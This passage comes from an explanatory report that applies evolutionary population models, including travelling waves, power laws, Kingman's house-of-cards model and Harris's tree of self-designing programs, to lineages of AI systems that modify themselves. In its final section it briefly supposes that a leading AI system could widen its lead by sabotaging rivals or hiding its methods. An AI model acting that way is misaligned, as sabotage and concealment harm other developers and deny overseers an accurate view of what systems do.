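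Wilke and colleagues tested the prediction in 2001 with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer. They used Avida, a platform in which each organism's genome is a loop of simple instructions that run on a virtual processor (*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*). From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main type from the low-rate population evolved to copy itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers made the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and the slower copier won in every pair once the rate was high enough. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, which re-examines the experiment, explains that adapting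 to a high mutation rate had made the slower types very robust.

Redundancy is one source of robustness. *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that a trait survives more mutations when many related genomes can produce it, because a mutation often leads from one of these genomes to another. Populations can evolve toward such groups of genomes without anyone designing for them. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer as a population of neural networks evolved at a high mutation rate, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. Harris also cites an experiment with RNA viruses as confirmation. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* describes the background to that experiment, a proposed treatment that overwhelms a virus with mutations and that robustness might help the virus resist.

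Selection doesn't always favor robustness. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports simulated contests between steep and flat populations whose overall replication rates were similar. The steep populations won all but one contest, and the one that lost was already close to its error threshold. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes a critical mutation rate above which the flatter peak has the advantage over the higher one. Robustness matters little well below that rate.

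"Survival of the flattest" is compatible with "survival of the fittest" if fitness includes the success of later descendants. *Relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* recommends treating robustness as a component of fitness, alongside replication speed.

A similar trade-off could arise among AI agents that edit their own code. Suppose one agent scores higher than another and so gets 40% more attempts at producing a child, but its code is intricate and only 33% of the edits leave a working program. If 49% of the other agent's edits work, that agent will have about 6% more working children despite its lower score. Clear, modular code that tolerates changes might therefore spread even if it doesn't improve performance.

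### The travelling wave

Selection uses up variation, so lasting progress requires a steady supply of helpful mutations. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Desai and Fisher (Daniel Fisher, not R. A. Fisher) calculate how fast a population improves with such a supply. In their basic model, a population of fixed size N reproduces asexually. Each member acquires helpful mutations at a rate U per generation, and each mutation adds the same amount, s, to the member's growth rate. The model leaves out harmful mutations.

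Most beneficial mutations vanish by chance, because a single mutant may die before it reproduces. The probability that its lineage survives is about s, the mutation's reproductive advantage. If s is 0.02, roughly 98% of these mutations disappear. A lineage that reaches about 1/s members, or 50 in this example, is large enough to grow reliably.

Suppose U is 0.00001. In a population of a thousand, a mutation that will survive appears about once in 5,000 generations and then takes only about 150 to spread. The members are therefore nearly identical most of the time, and the population improves in separate steps. In this regime, a population twice as large improves twice as fast.

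In a population of a million, a surviving mutation appears every five generations but takes about 500 generations to spread, and around a hundred others arise in that time. Without sex, mutations in different lineages can't combine in one descendant, so most mutations are lost when another lineage takes over. The lineage that takes over has usually gained a second and third mutation while it was still rare.

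The population settles into a bell-shaped distribution of fitness that moves upwards at a steady speed, which biologists call a travelling wave. Nearly all members are close to the average. A small group at the front, which Desai and Fisher call the "nose", has q more helpful mutations than the average member. Two processes determine the size of this lead:

- The leaders' growth advantage over the average is qs. They need about ln(s/U)/(qs) generations to produce the next successful mutant, which moves the front forward by s. The front therefore advances at a speed of about qs²/ln(s/U).
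- A new leading group needs about 2 ln(Ns)/(qs) generations to grow into a large part of the population. By then the mean has risen by qs, so the mean advances at a speed of about (qs)²/[2 ln(Ns)].

The wave keeps its shape only if the front and the mean move at the same speed. Setting the expressions for their speeds equal gives q ≈ 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U).

This balance explains why most members stay near the average even though the front keeps advancing. The front moves at a speed proportional to its lead over the average, but the average moves at a speed proportional to the square of that lead. If the leaders get unusually far ahead, their descendants take over faster and the average catches up. If the lead shrinks, the average slows down more than the front does, and the lead grows again.

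A more careful calculation, which takes account of chance at the front, gives an approximate speed for large populations:

v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]²

With s = 0.02 and U = 0.00001, this produces the following results.

| | Population of 1 million | Population of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' extra mutations (q) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Leaders' growth advantage over the average | 5.2 percentage points | 7.6 percentage points |
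| Standard deviation of growth rates | 0.9 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |
| Time for the average member to gain one mutation | 237 generations | 135 generations |
| Rise in mean growth rate per 1,000 generations | 8.5 percentage points | 14.8 percentage points |

Making the population a hundred times larger makes evolution only about 1.75 times as fast (about 1.47 times by the rougher calculation). Most of the extra members are in the bulk of the wave, where helpful mutations are lost because the lineages around the average will soon die out. In the population of a million, a new leading group starts to grow reliably once it has about 20 members, and the future population descends from groups like this one.

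The benefit and frequency of helpful mutations affect the speed of evolution more than the number of members does. In the population of a million, evolution becomes about 2.4 times as fast if helpful mutations arise ten times as often, and about 3.5 times as fast if each one is twice as beneficial. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* applies the formula to organisms with two modules whose genes always stay together. If mutations in both modules are equally beneficial, each module contributes to progress in proportion to how often helpful mutations arise in it.

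The wave also agrees with Fisher's theorem, since its speed equals the variance in growth rates wherever selection outweighs mutation. Desai and Fisher show that mutations at the front maintain this variance, whose source the theorem doesn't explain. Without those mutations, the distribution would collapse to a narrow peak near the fittest member, and progress would stop. A calculation that ignores chance and treats the population as infinite wrongly predicts that evolution will accelerate without limit, because it allows tiny fractions of an extremely fit mutant to exist and multiply.

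### What experiments with microbes found

Yeast populations are large enough to test these predictions. In *High-resolution lineage tracking reveals traveling wave of adaptation in laboratory yeast*, Nguyen Ba, Cvijović and colleagues followed two populations for 1,000 generations, one in a rich medium and the other in the same medium with acetic acid. They labelled each population with about 50,000 DNA barcodes, short sequences that descendants inherit, and added new barcodes every 100 generations. Each cell's string of barcodes recorded its ancestry. They could detect helpful mutations in lineages that made up only about one ten-thousandth of the population.

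The range of fitness widened at first as many mutations appeared in the original strain. The mean then rose and less fit lineages began to die out, while new mutations kept creating fitter ones. The distribution moved upwards without collapsing, as the theory predicts. According to Nguyen Ba and colleagues, nobody had observed this directly before.

The experiment also showed that early leaders had a compounding advantage. A larger lineage has more chances to acquire another helpful mutation, and a fast-growing lineage is less likely to lose it by chance. Fit lineages accumulated both weak and strong mutations, whereas less fit ones could keep only strong ones. But a lineage's initial fitness only modestly predicted its fate. Lineages much less fit than the leaders regularly acquired a strong mutation and overtook them. In the population with acetic acid, a much less fit lineage gained two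 strong mutations and passed the one that seemed to be winning. The researchers confirmed this by rerunning part of the experiment.

Such overtaking is a problem for the simple theory. Earlier analyses mostly covered conditions in which the whole future population descends from one of the fittest lineages, and treated exceptions as minor disturbances. Nguyen Ba and colleagues conclude that overtaking is routine and that existing models don't account for it adequately. The wave may therefore describe the population's overall shape well but predict poorly which lineage will win.

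The amount of variation can also change sharply. Blundell et al. (2019) tracked about 500,000 barcodes in yeast populations of roughly 500 million cells, three short of carbon and three short of nitrogen. At first, thousands of independent mutations increased the diversity of adapting lineages. Later, a handful of lineages dominated and diversity crashed.

Progress tends to slow in a constant environment. *Evolution of resistance under alternative models of selective interference* summarises experiments on bacteria, fungi and viruses in which helpful mutations brought smaller benefits the later they occurred. In the basic wave model, every mutation brings the same benefit, so the model would overestimate long-run progress in these populations. The wave's speed depends strongly on that benefit, so even a gradual decline in the benefit would slow the wave considerably.

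### Which assumptions fail for software

The Price equation applies to software because it follows from definitions, and Fisher's theorem applies when programs are copied exactly and their fitness stays fixed. The travelling wave is less certain to apply, because it depends on how mutations arise and how lineages compete.

Current experiments with self-editing agents are far too small for the formula, which requires Ns to be much greater than 1. A run with 80 variants and improvements of 2% has an Ns of 1.6. A good variant also need not be lost by chance while it is rare, because an archive can keep every variant. Chance enters through testing instead, where a noisy score may lead the experimenter to ignore the best variant or build on a mediocre one.

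Damage is less of a problem for software than for organisms, because a lineage with saved versions can undo a bad edit. The error threshold therefore need not apply if tests reliably detect the damage, but it could still matter if agents edited themselves continuously and nobody checked the results.

Programs can also combine improvements from separate lineages, which asexual organisms can't do. In the travelling wave, many helpful mutations are wasted because they arise outside the leading lineage. If a developer could copy each of them into the leading program, a larger population would help more than the formula predicts. This works only for compatible improvements, and two useful edits to the same part of a program may conflict.

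In the basic model, every member produces helpful mutations at the same rate and with the same benefit. A self-modifying system could improve the process that generates its own edits, so that both the rate and the benefit rise with capability, although there is no sign of this in He's logs. Harris drops the assumption of small random mutations for systems that completely redesign their descendants.

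The size of single changes is the difference that most affects the shape of the distribution. The wave stays compact because its leaders advance in small, equal steps, which gives the bulk of the population time to catch up. It keeps its bell shape only if no single step is large compared with its width. The edits in He's logs varied so much in their effects that a single edit could sometimes move an agent past most of its rivals. If very large improvements are rare but not extremely rare, a single variant can land far beyond the front.

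## How a few members can pull far ahead of the rest

In the travelling wave, the leaders stay near the average because they advance in small, equal steps and their descendants soon make up most of the population. Members can end up much further apart when gains multiply, when some lineages have had longer to grow, or when a single modification can be very large.

Being far ahead in capability is different from having most of the descendants. One system can be ten times as capable as the other 999 in its population even if it has no descendants. When a thousand systems are all exact copies of one ancestor, its lineage has taken over the population, but no member is more capable than any other.

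### Gains that multiply

Suppose that many systems start out equally capable and each modifies itself for T rounds, with every round multiplying its capability by a random factor Z. Its final capability is

C = C₀ × Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the rounds are independent and ln Z has mean m and standard deviation σ, then ln C has mean ln C₀ + mT and standard deviation σ√T. Capability is then approximately lognormal, like other products of many independent factors.

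The ratio between the leaders' capability and the typical member's keeps rising, even though the spread grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The spread is measured on a logarithmic scale, where a fixed distance is a fixed ratio in capability. In the following example, all systems start with a capability of 1, and each round multiplies each system's capability by 1.2 or 0.9 with equal chance.

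| Rounds | Median | Mean | Top 1% begins at | Ratio of that threshold to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 11.5 | 73 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 47 | 132 | 1,330 | 28 |
| 200 | 2,200 | 17,300 | 250,000 | 114 |

After 50 rounds, about two thirds of the systems are below the mean, because a few very high values pull it up. The leaders are ahead only because of luck, and their odds of improving in round 51 are the same as everyone else's.

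If each round instead added 0.2 or subtracted 0.1, the median after 50 rounds would be 3.5 and the top 1% would begin at about 6, only 1.7 times as high. More rounds would shrink that ratio. The long tail therefore depends on assuming that a system at 100 gains a hundred times as much from a good round as a system at 1.

The effects of some software improvements multiply. If one edit cuts the computing power a task needs by 10%, and an unrelated edit cuts the remainder by 10%, the task needs 81% of the original amount. Such savings can't continue forever, because each one leaves less waste to remove. As later edits save smaller percentages, the spread in capability across the population grows more slowly.

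Compounding also requires children to keep all of their parent's lead, and in He's logs they kept only about 65% of it. If lineages in the example above kept 65% of their lead on the log scale in each round, the spread would soon stop growing, and the top 1% would begin at about 1.6 times the median no matter how many rounds followed. Part of the loss in He's data is probably due to noise in the parents' scores, so this estimate of the limit may be too low. A fixed ceiling, such as a maximum test score of 100%, cuts off the tail more abruptly.

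Copying the leader also limits gaps. If every system in the example restarted from the best one every ten rounds, the cutoff for the top 1% would never exceed 2.9 times the median. Large gaps from compounding are therefore most plausible among lineages that develop separately for a long time and whose progress is measured on a scale without a nearby ceiling.

### Lineages that started earlier

Some lineages may be much larger than others simply because they are older. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, show that exponential growth leads to a power law when the ages of the growing things vary in a common way. The simplest case takes a few steps:

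1. Each lineage starts with one member and grows at rate μ, so at age t it has e^(μt) members.
2. New lineages keep appearing, and the number of lineages grows at rate ν. Most lineages are therefore young, and the share older than t is e^(−νt).
3. A lineage has more than x members if it is older than ln(x)/μ.
4. The share of lineages with more than x members is therefore e^(−ν ln(x)/μ), which equals x^(−ν/μ).

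The power law's exponent is ν/μ, where ν is the growth rate of the number of lineages and μ is the growth rate of each lineage. The statistician Udny Yule used a version of this model in the 1920s to explain why a few biological genera contain very many species while most contain few.

If each lineage doubles in size every three months and the number of lineages doubles every six months, the exponent is 0.5. After three years, there are 64 lineages with 6,112 members in total, of which the founding lineage has 4,096, or 67%. If the doubling times are swapped, the exponent is 2, and the founding lineage has 64 of about 6,900 members, or less than 1%. In both cases every member reproduces at the same rate, so the founding lineage's only advantage is its age.

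*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* presents the argument using the final sizes of lineages that die out at random times, and the mathematics is the same. Reed and Hughes also let individual members die. These deaths slow each lineage's net growth, which raises the exponent and makes the tail thinner.

New AI lineages often begin as modified copies of existing systems, so the rate at which they appear may depend on how fast the population grows. *Early life imprints the hierarchy of T cell clone sizes* (2020) compares several growth models of this type and explains that the exponent is always 1 when the same process drives both population growth and the appearance of new types. With an exponent of 1, lineages of 100 to 200 members together hold about as much of the population as lineages of 1,000 to 2,000. Lineage sizes still differ enormously, but the founding lineage doesn't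 automatically hold a majority.

Compounding and age can also work together. Suppose that capability follows the earlier example, with factors of 1.2 and 0.9, but that each lineage has a 2% chance of ending in any round, so that the average lineage lasts 50 rounds. Reed and Hughes's method gives a power-law tail whose exponent a solves

½(1.2^a + 0.9^a) = 1/0.98

The solution is about 0.47, so the share of lineages above a high level falls by a factor of only 1.4 each time the level doubles. More than 3% of lineages finish above 1,000. If every lineage lasted exactly 50 rounds, about one in ten million would. The average lifetime is 50 rounds in both cases, and nearly all the extra outliers are lineages that lasted much longer than that.

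Reed and Hughes support their theory with data on 19,399 places in the United States, 1,829 genera of North American plants, incomes, surnames and web files. The largest values fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law predicts, but this is weak evidence because a lognormal can look much the same. *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter's complaint that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws examined in one review failed statistical tests. *Predicted and Verified Deviations from Zipf's law in Ecology of Competing Products* (2011) recommends a more convincing test, which is to measure the rates of birth, death and growth directly, calculate the exponent from them and compare it with the observed one.

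AI lineages meet the growth assumption only for a while. Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest model families on Hugging Face and found S-curves, in which a family grows quickly and then levels off. Because older families stop growing, the power law ends near the size at which they level off. Limited computing power would similarly cap the number of running copies.

Age would produce a power law in capability if every lineage improved exponentially and every new one started from the same low level. These assumptions are harder to meet for capability than for size. A developer starting a new lineage today would normally begin with a good published model, so the lineage would inherit much of the progress that older ones had made. Age can therefore give a lineage a lasting lead only if others can't copy what it has learned.

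### Rare large jumps

A member can also get ahead through one exceptional modification. *A simple model for the balance between selection and mutation* (Kingman, 1978) studies an extreme case in which a modified child's fitness is random and unrelated to its parent's. Biologists call this the "house of cards" model because a single mutation brings down everything that evolution has built. The child is usually less fit than its parent but may occasionally be much fitter.

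Fitness in the model runs from 0 to 1. In each generation, a share β of the population consists of modified children, whose fitness comes from a fixed distribution q. The rest are exact copies of members of the previous generation, which reproduce in proportion to their fitness. Dereich and Mörters (2012), in *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation*, write the rule in a form equivalent to

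new share at fitness x = (1 − β) × (x/w) × old share at x + β × q(x)

where w is the mean fitness. For some choices of β and q, a fixed share of the population gathers at the highest possible fitness, which mathematicians call condensation. The condition follows from the rule:

1. If a group at fitness 1 is to keep a constant share, then (1 − β)/w must equal 1, since new draws almost never land exactly at the top. The mean fitness is therefore 1 − β.
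2. The share of any group with a lower fitness x is then multiplied by x in every generation.
3. A batch of modified children at fitness x shrinks to x times its original share, then x², x³ and so on. The batches from all past generations add up to βq(x)/(1 − x).
4. Adding up this amount for all values of x gives the total share below the top. If the total is less than 1, the remainder must be at the top.

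Condensation therefore occurs when

β ∫ q(x)/(1 − x) dx < 1

and the share at the top is 1 minus the left-hand side. This agrees with the result that Dereich and Mörters give.

Suppose new draws have density 2(1 − x), so low values are common and values near 1 are rare, and 10% of each generation is modified. The integral is 2, and the left-hand side is 0.2. In the long run, 80% of the population is at the top and the other 20% is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean fitness is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as the first step requires. The share at the top falls to 50% if a quarter of each generation is modified, and to zero if half is. *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* (2020) attributes condensation to selection dominating mutation.

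Dereich and Mörters prove that after n generations the group's distance from the maximum is of order 1/n. In this example, the average distance is about 2/n, or 0.02 after 100 generations.

In the final distribution, most members are as capable as the best, and a minority of recently modified members trails behind. Exceptional members are rare only until selection multiplies them, and the ceiling prevents any of them from getting far ahead of the others.

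Condensation in the strict sense depends on a fine detail of q. If a new draw is equally likely to have any fitness from 0 to 1, the integral is infinite and condensation never occurs. But with a modification rate of 10%, about 54% of the population still ends up within 0.01 of the maximum fitness, so for practical purposes this population is much like one with condensation.

Park and Krug (2007), in *Evolution in random fitness landscapes*, removed the upper limit on fitness and studied finite populations. Growth in fitness then depends on how often modifications draw very high fitness values. If higher values become exponentially rarer, mean fitness eventually rises only with the logarithm of the number of modifications tried. If the distribution of values has a power-law tail with exponent α, mean fitness rises as that number to the power 1/α. When α is 2, trying a hundred times as many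 modifications produces ten times the mean fitness.

The gap between the best draw and the second best differs in the same way. With exponential draws, the best leads by an average of one mean draw, however many draws there are, so as the number of draws grows, the lead becomes small relative to the size of the best draw. With power-law draws and an exponent of 2, the best is typically about 1.4 times the second best, and this ratio doesn't shrink with more draws. A house-of-cards model therefore puts one member far ahead only if the modifications themselves have a heavy-tailed distribution.

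In this model, a child of the best system has the same chance of reaching any given fitness as a child of the worst, so improvements become rarer as the population gets better. Park and Krug contrast this with models in which a mutation multiplies the parent's fitness, so each lineage builds on the fitness it already has.

Current AI systems fit Kingman's house-of-cards model only in part. Many edits in He's logs broke the agent, which resembles a collapse, but the working children inherited most of the differences between their parents. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) finds that lineage helps predict a language model's performance, which also contradicts Kingman's assumption. A system that designed its successor from scratch might fit that assumption better. Even then, developers could use saved versions to discard poor successors, so fewer poor systems would trail the leaders than in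 Kingman's model.

Descendants of open models can inherit rare jumps in capability. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses Hugging Face family trees to study how language models became able to handle images. Only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generation models (0.218%) produced a model labelled for tasks that combine images and text. When the parent already had such a label, 65.9% of the fine-tuned children had one too. As a result, 94.5% of the fine-tuned image-and-text models had a parent of the same kind.

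The jumps came in bursts, with a peak of ten among 1,061 cases in November 2024, and did not become steadily more common over time. Cebrian's labels record what a model is for, not how well it works, so they can't show how large the jumps were in capability. About 60% of the image-and-text models have no recorded parent, although many such models reuse an existing language model as a component, so the true rate of transfer from text models is probably higher than the fine-tuning records suggest.

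### When most members descend from one

In a population of fixed size, a large lead tends to disappear as the leader's descendants replace the other members. A variant with twice the fitness of its rivals grows from one member in a thousand to about half the population in ten generations. Soon afterwards, nearly every member descends from it and, if copying is exact, is as capable as it was. Park and Krug's model eventually behaves like a small population in Desai and Fisher's model, with improvements so rare that each one spreads to every member before the next arises.

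One member's descendants can take over a population even if that member had no advantage. If 80 equally fit members reproduce at random and the population stays the same size, all members will eventually share a single ancestor that lived, on average, about 160 generations earlier. Common descent is therefore not evidence that the ancestor was unusually capable.

Populations that keep growing can behave differently. *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes* (Dereich, Mailler and Mörters, 2016) analyses a random version of Kingman's model in which members never die and each modified child founds a new family of its unmodified copies. Under the same condition as before, a fixed share of the population gathers near the highest fitness. For a common class of fitness distributions, Dereich and colleagues prove that this group contains many families and that even the largest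 family's share of the population tends towards zero, although physicists had called this the "winner-takes-all" phase of a closely related network model.

The theorem applies to a population that grows without limit. With the redraws and modification rate of the earlier example, the population eventually grows by a factor of e roughly every 1.1 units of time, so it reaches a million members after about 15 units. The theorem does not establish how small the largest family's share is by then. If the supply of computing power is fixed, the constant-size model is more appropriate, and in that model one variant can take over completely.

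Which family becomes the largest depends on when each one starts and how fast it grows. Suppose one family starts with a single member and doubles every two months, and another starts the same way six months later but doubles every month. The newcomer catches up in month 12, when each has 64 members. If the newcomer instead doubles every 1.8 months, it doesn't catch up until month 60, when each family would have about a billion members. A latecomer that grows only slightly faster may therefore never catch up, because the population is likely to run out of computing power first.

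Mailler, Mörters and Senkevich (2019), in *Competing growth processes with random growth rates and random birth times*, analyzed this competition among many families. The early families have had more time to grow, but the later ones are more numerous and so more likely to include an exceptionally fast one. In their simplest case, the number of families grows at rate λ, and the chance that a family's growth rate is within a small distance h of the maximum is h^α. The largest family at a late time t then typically began at around (α/λ) ln t, which is early compared with t but usually well after the first family began. The result requires a highest possible growth rate. Without one, total growth becomes faster than exponential, and their method no longer applies.

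In Cebrian's data, a few open models account for a large share of the descendants. One parent, donut-base, a model for reading images of documents, accounts for 28.2% of the recorded cases in which someone fine-tuned one image-and-text model to make another. The top three parents account for 48.9%. A few founders dominated early on, and later descendants came from a wider range of parents.

The most popular parents were not always the strongest models available. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL accounts for 9.3% of these cases, while the 7-billion-parameter version, which is presumably more capable, accounts for 8.6%. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has 52 fine-tuned children, and the 4-billion-parameter version has 51. Smaller models cost less to fine-tune and run, which probably helps them gain descendants even when they are less capable.

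## What changes when systems design their own descendants

Most of the models so far assume that changes arise at random. A program that designs its successor chooses the changes itself, so its choices may be consistently good or consistently bad. In April 2026, Harris published a theory of how selection affects a population of such programs.

Earlier mathematical work on evolving programs kept mutation random. *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) follows a single program as it mutates and climbs a fitness landscape, and proves in two versions of the model that evolution occurs. Fitness never falls in such a model, because hill-climbing discards any change that lowers it. Harris doesn't assume that anything discards bad designs, so whether fitness rises is an open question.

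### The tree of programs

Harris's model starts with one program, the root of an infinite tree. Each program designs each of its possible successors with a fixed probability, and a skilled designer is a program that is likely to design good ones. Humans determine a program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its successors get.

Suppose a program has 10 units of computing power and a fitness of 2, and designs successor A with 70% probability and successor B with 30% probability. In the next generation, A gets 14 units and B gets 6. The model then rescales the totals into shares that add up to 100%, so the ratios between programs' fitness values affect the shares, but their absolute sizes don't.

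In Harris's tree, each program has exactly one parent and a lineage can never return to an earlier program, whereas on a biological fitness landscape a later mutation can undo an earlier one. Even an exact copy counts as a new program, one generation further from the root. Every generation therefore consists entirely of new programs. Harris follows lineages instead of types because the population can't settle into fixed proportions, as one with a finite number of types can.

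### The long-run growth of a lineage

A program with high fitness may design poor successors. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.3. A's lineage is three times as large as B's after one generation, but B's overtakes it in the eighth generation and is about 42 times as large after 30.

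Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, before rescaling, and the lineage started with one unit of computing power, then

lineage exponent = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This exponent is the lineage's average growth factor per generation. Z(s) is the product of the lineage's mean fitness in each generation so far, so the exponent is the long-run geometric mean of those values. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2. In the example above, A's exponent is 1.1 and B's is 1.3. The fitness of A and B does not affect these exponents because it counts only once. A program's own test score can therefore be a poor guide to whether to build on it. Some experimenters with coding agents now choose parents by how well their descendants perform.

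A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything in the descendant's. If one part of the population has a higher exponent than the rest combined, its share approaches 100%. When exponents are equal, smaller differences decide the outcome. For example, a line of programs whose fitness is always 1 eventually displaces one whose fitness is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, though both have an exponent of 1.

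Some lineages have no exponent because their average fitness never settles. This happens, for example, if fitness alternates between long periods at 1 and long periods at 2, and each period is far longer than all the earlier ones combined. Harris handles these cases with upper and lower exponents, the highest and lowest values the average repeatedly approaches.

### Why fitness need not rise

Suppose every program designs two successors with equal probability, one with 90% of its own fitness and the other with 80%. Selection favours the better successor in every generation, but mean fitness still falls towards zero because even the better successor is less fit than its parent. Fisher's theorem doesn't prevent this because it assumes that children are exact copies. Harris's model therefore doesn't guarantee progress without a further assumption about what programs design.

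Fitness does rise in Harris's binary tree. The root has a fitness of 1 and designs two successors with equal probability, one with a fitness of 1.5 and the other with 0.5. Their successors gain or lose 0.25, and the size of the change halves with each later generation. A lineage that always takes the better step approaches a fitness of 2 without reaching it.

A wrong step does permanent damage here, because all the later steps together can only just make up for it. Descendants of the root's worse child can approach a fitness of 1 but never exceed it, while those of the better child can approach 2. Harris proves that each program's exponent equals the upper limit of its descendants' fitness:

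1. The lineage can't grow faster than this limit, since no descendant has a higher fitness.
2. Now count only the descendants whose first m steps were all better ones. They receive only a small fraction of the lineage's computing power, but this reduction happens once.
3. From then on, all these descendants have a fitness close to the limit, and the lineage grows at least as fast as they do. Over many generations, the one-time reduction has almost no effect on average growth.
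4. Choosing a larger m brings their fitness as close to the limit as desired, so the exponent can't be below it.

Only programs that have taken every better step have an exponent of 2. Selection eventually removes the descendants of all other programs, a process Harris calls winnowing.

| Generation | Mean fitness | Share descended from the root's better child | Share held by the fittest program |
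|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 75% | 38% |
| 3 | 1.45 | 90% | 26% |
| 4 | 1.55 | 96% | 17% |

The fittest program makes up a shrinking share of the population, even as the descendants of its ancestors take over. At any time, most programs belong to recent side branches that selection has not yet removed, and their fitness is not far below that of the fittest program. The population ends up clustered just under a fitness of 2, and nearly all of it descends from the fittest program in each early generation.

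### Locked copies

Fitness can keep rising in the binary tree because every program in it has a fitter child. Harris looked for a condition that would have the same effect in any tree. One candidate is that every program has at least some minimum probability, η, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could meet this condition by proposing itself as one of its successors.

This guarantees that if the highest reachable fitness is f*, the long-run average growth factor is at least η × f*. Harris proves this by following only the successors that are no worse than their parents. Starting from a program with fitness f, this group grows by a factor of at least η × f in every generation, and some program has a fitness as close to f* as desired.

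Mean fitness can still fluctuate forever. In one of Harris's examples, a main line of programs always has a fitness of 1, but each program also designs a weaker side branch, which is useless in even generations and moderately fit in odd ones. Because the main line keeps producing these weaker branches, mean fitness stays well below 1. If η is 50% and the moderately fit branches have a fitness of 0.5, mean fitness ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.625, and the geometric mean of those values is 0.5, the guaranteed floor.

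Harris's stronger condition is that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and from then on only copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to f*, and the share of the population with fitness noticeably below f* shrinks to zero. The proof compares two parts of the population:

1. Choose a level a slightly below f*. Some program has a fitness above a, and its locked copies grow by more than a factor of a in every generation.
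2. Everything other than the locked copies above a grows by a factor of at most a. For programs with a fitness of a or less, this is immediate.
3. An unlocked program above a has a high fitness, but at least a share η of its offspring are locked copies above a. The rest grow by a factor of at most (1 − η) × f*, which is below a if a is close enough to f*.
4. The locked copies above a therefore take over. Since this holds for every a just below f*, fitness concentrates at f*.

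The limit f* covers only programs that the root's descendants have some chance of designing. If no program in the tree would ever produce a particular brilliant design, selection can't favor it, and the population may concentrate at a mediocre level.

The theorem also gives no timetable. Suppose f* is 2, η is 10%, and locked copies with a fitness of 1.95 make up 0.1% of the population. If everything else grows by a factor of 1.9 each generation, the locked copies take about 270 generations to reach half of the population.

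Locking has another drawback. Harris proves that locked copies, which never improve, eventually make up almost the whole population. In another of his examples, a single line of programs, called the spine, has fitness values of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. A share η of each program's offspring are locked copies of it, and the rest are copies of the next program on the spine. Mean fitness converges to 1, as the theorem implies. If η is 10%, the most common members after 1,000 generations are locked copies of roughly the 90th program, with a fitness of about 0.99. The newest program on the spine makes up only about one part in 10³⁹ of the population.

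Harris's mathematics allows such tiny shares, but a real population can't contain a fraction of a program. In a population of a million, the spine would probably die out before generation 200, leaving only locked members and ending improvement. An archive of saved versions would avoid this, because stored programs don't crowd out new designs.

### When fitness has no upper limit

If fitness can rise without limit, locking no longer makes the population cluster. Harris gives an example with another spine, where fitness rises so fast that each program has more offspring than all earlier programs combined. Most of these offspring are failures with zero fitness, a share η are locked copies of the parent, and a small share are the next program on the spine.

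Suppose 10% of the leader's offspring are locked copies, 1% are the next leader and 89% are failures, and each leader is a thousand times as fit as the one before. The population then keeps the following shape in every generation.

| Part of the population | Share of members | Fitness compared with the newest leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed designs | 88% | 0 |
| Locked copies of earlier leaders | 11% | At most 0.001 |
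| Newest leader | 1% | 1 |

The median fitness is always zero, while the mean rises a thousandfold per generation. The newest leader accounts for about 99% of the population's total fitness. The failures disappear after one generation, but the leader's offspring always include new failures.

The theorem for bounded fitness fails here. Its proof relies on the locked copies of a good program outgrowing the rest of the population, but in this example a far better program appears before they can. Harris proves that mean fitness can't stay below any fixed level forever. If it stayed below M, the population could grow by at most a factor of M per generation, but the locked copies of some program with fitness above M would alone grow faster than that. He does not know whether mean fitness can keep falling back to low values between its peaks.

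Fitness can be unlimited even when computing power is limited, because only the ratios between programs' fitness matter. With a fixed amount of hardware, developers could produce the same pattern if, in every generation, they gave copies of the newest leader a thousand times as much computing power for their successors as an equal number of copies of the previous leader. They might do so even if the newest leader solved only 2% more problems. Fitness would then be highly unequal even though capability varied little. In Harris's model, the shape of the fitness distribution depends on the developers' allocation rule as well as on what the programs can do.

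### What the model leaves out

Harris acknowledges that his programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to one another. A program also can't change how it designs successors when a rival pulls ahead, because its design probabilities are fixed. A leader in the model gains nothing from sabotaging its competitors or hiding its methods, though either could widen a lead among real systems.

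The tree also excludes merged codebases and partial reuse of earlier systems. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that developers share AI innovations so freely that lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". This is a serious problem for the lineage exponent, because a program from a failing lineage has a low exponent even if it contributed an excellent component that survives in the leader.

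Chance is missing too, so the model's claims about eventual takeover are most reliable for large populations and for designs that programs propose often.

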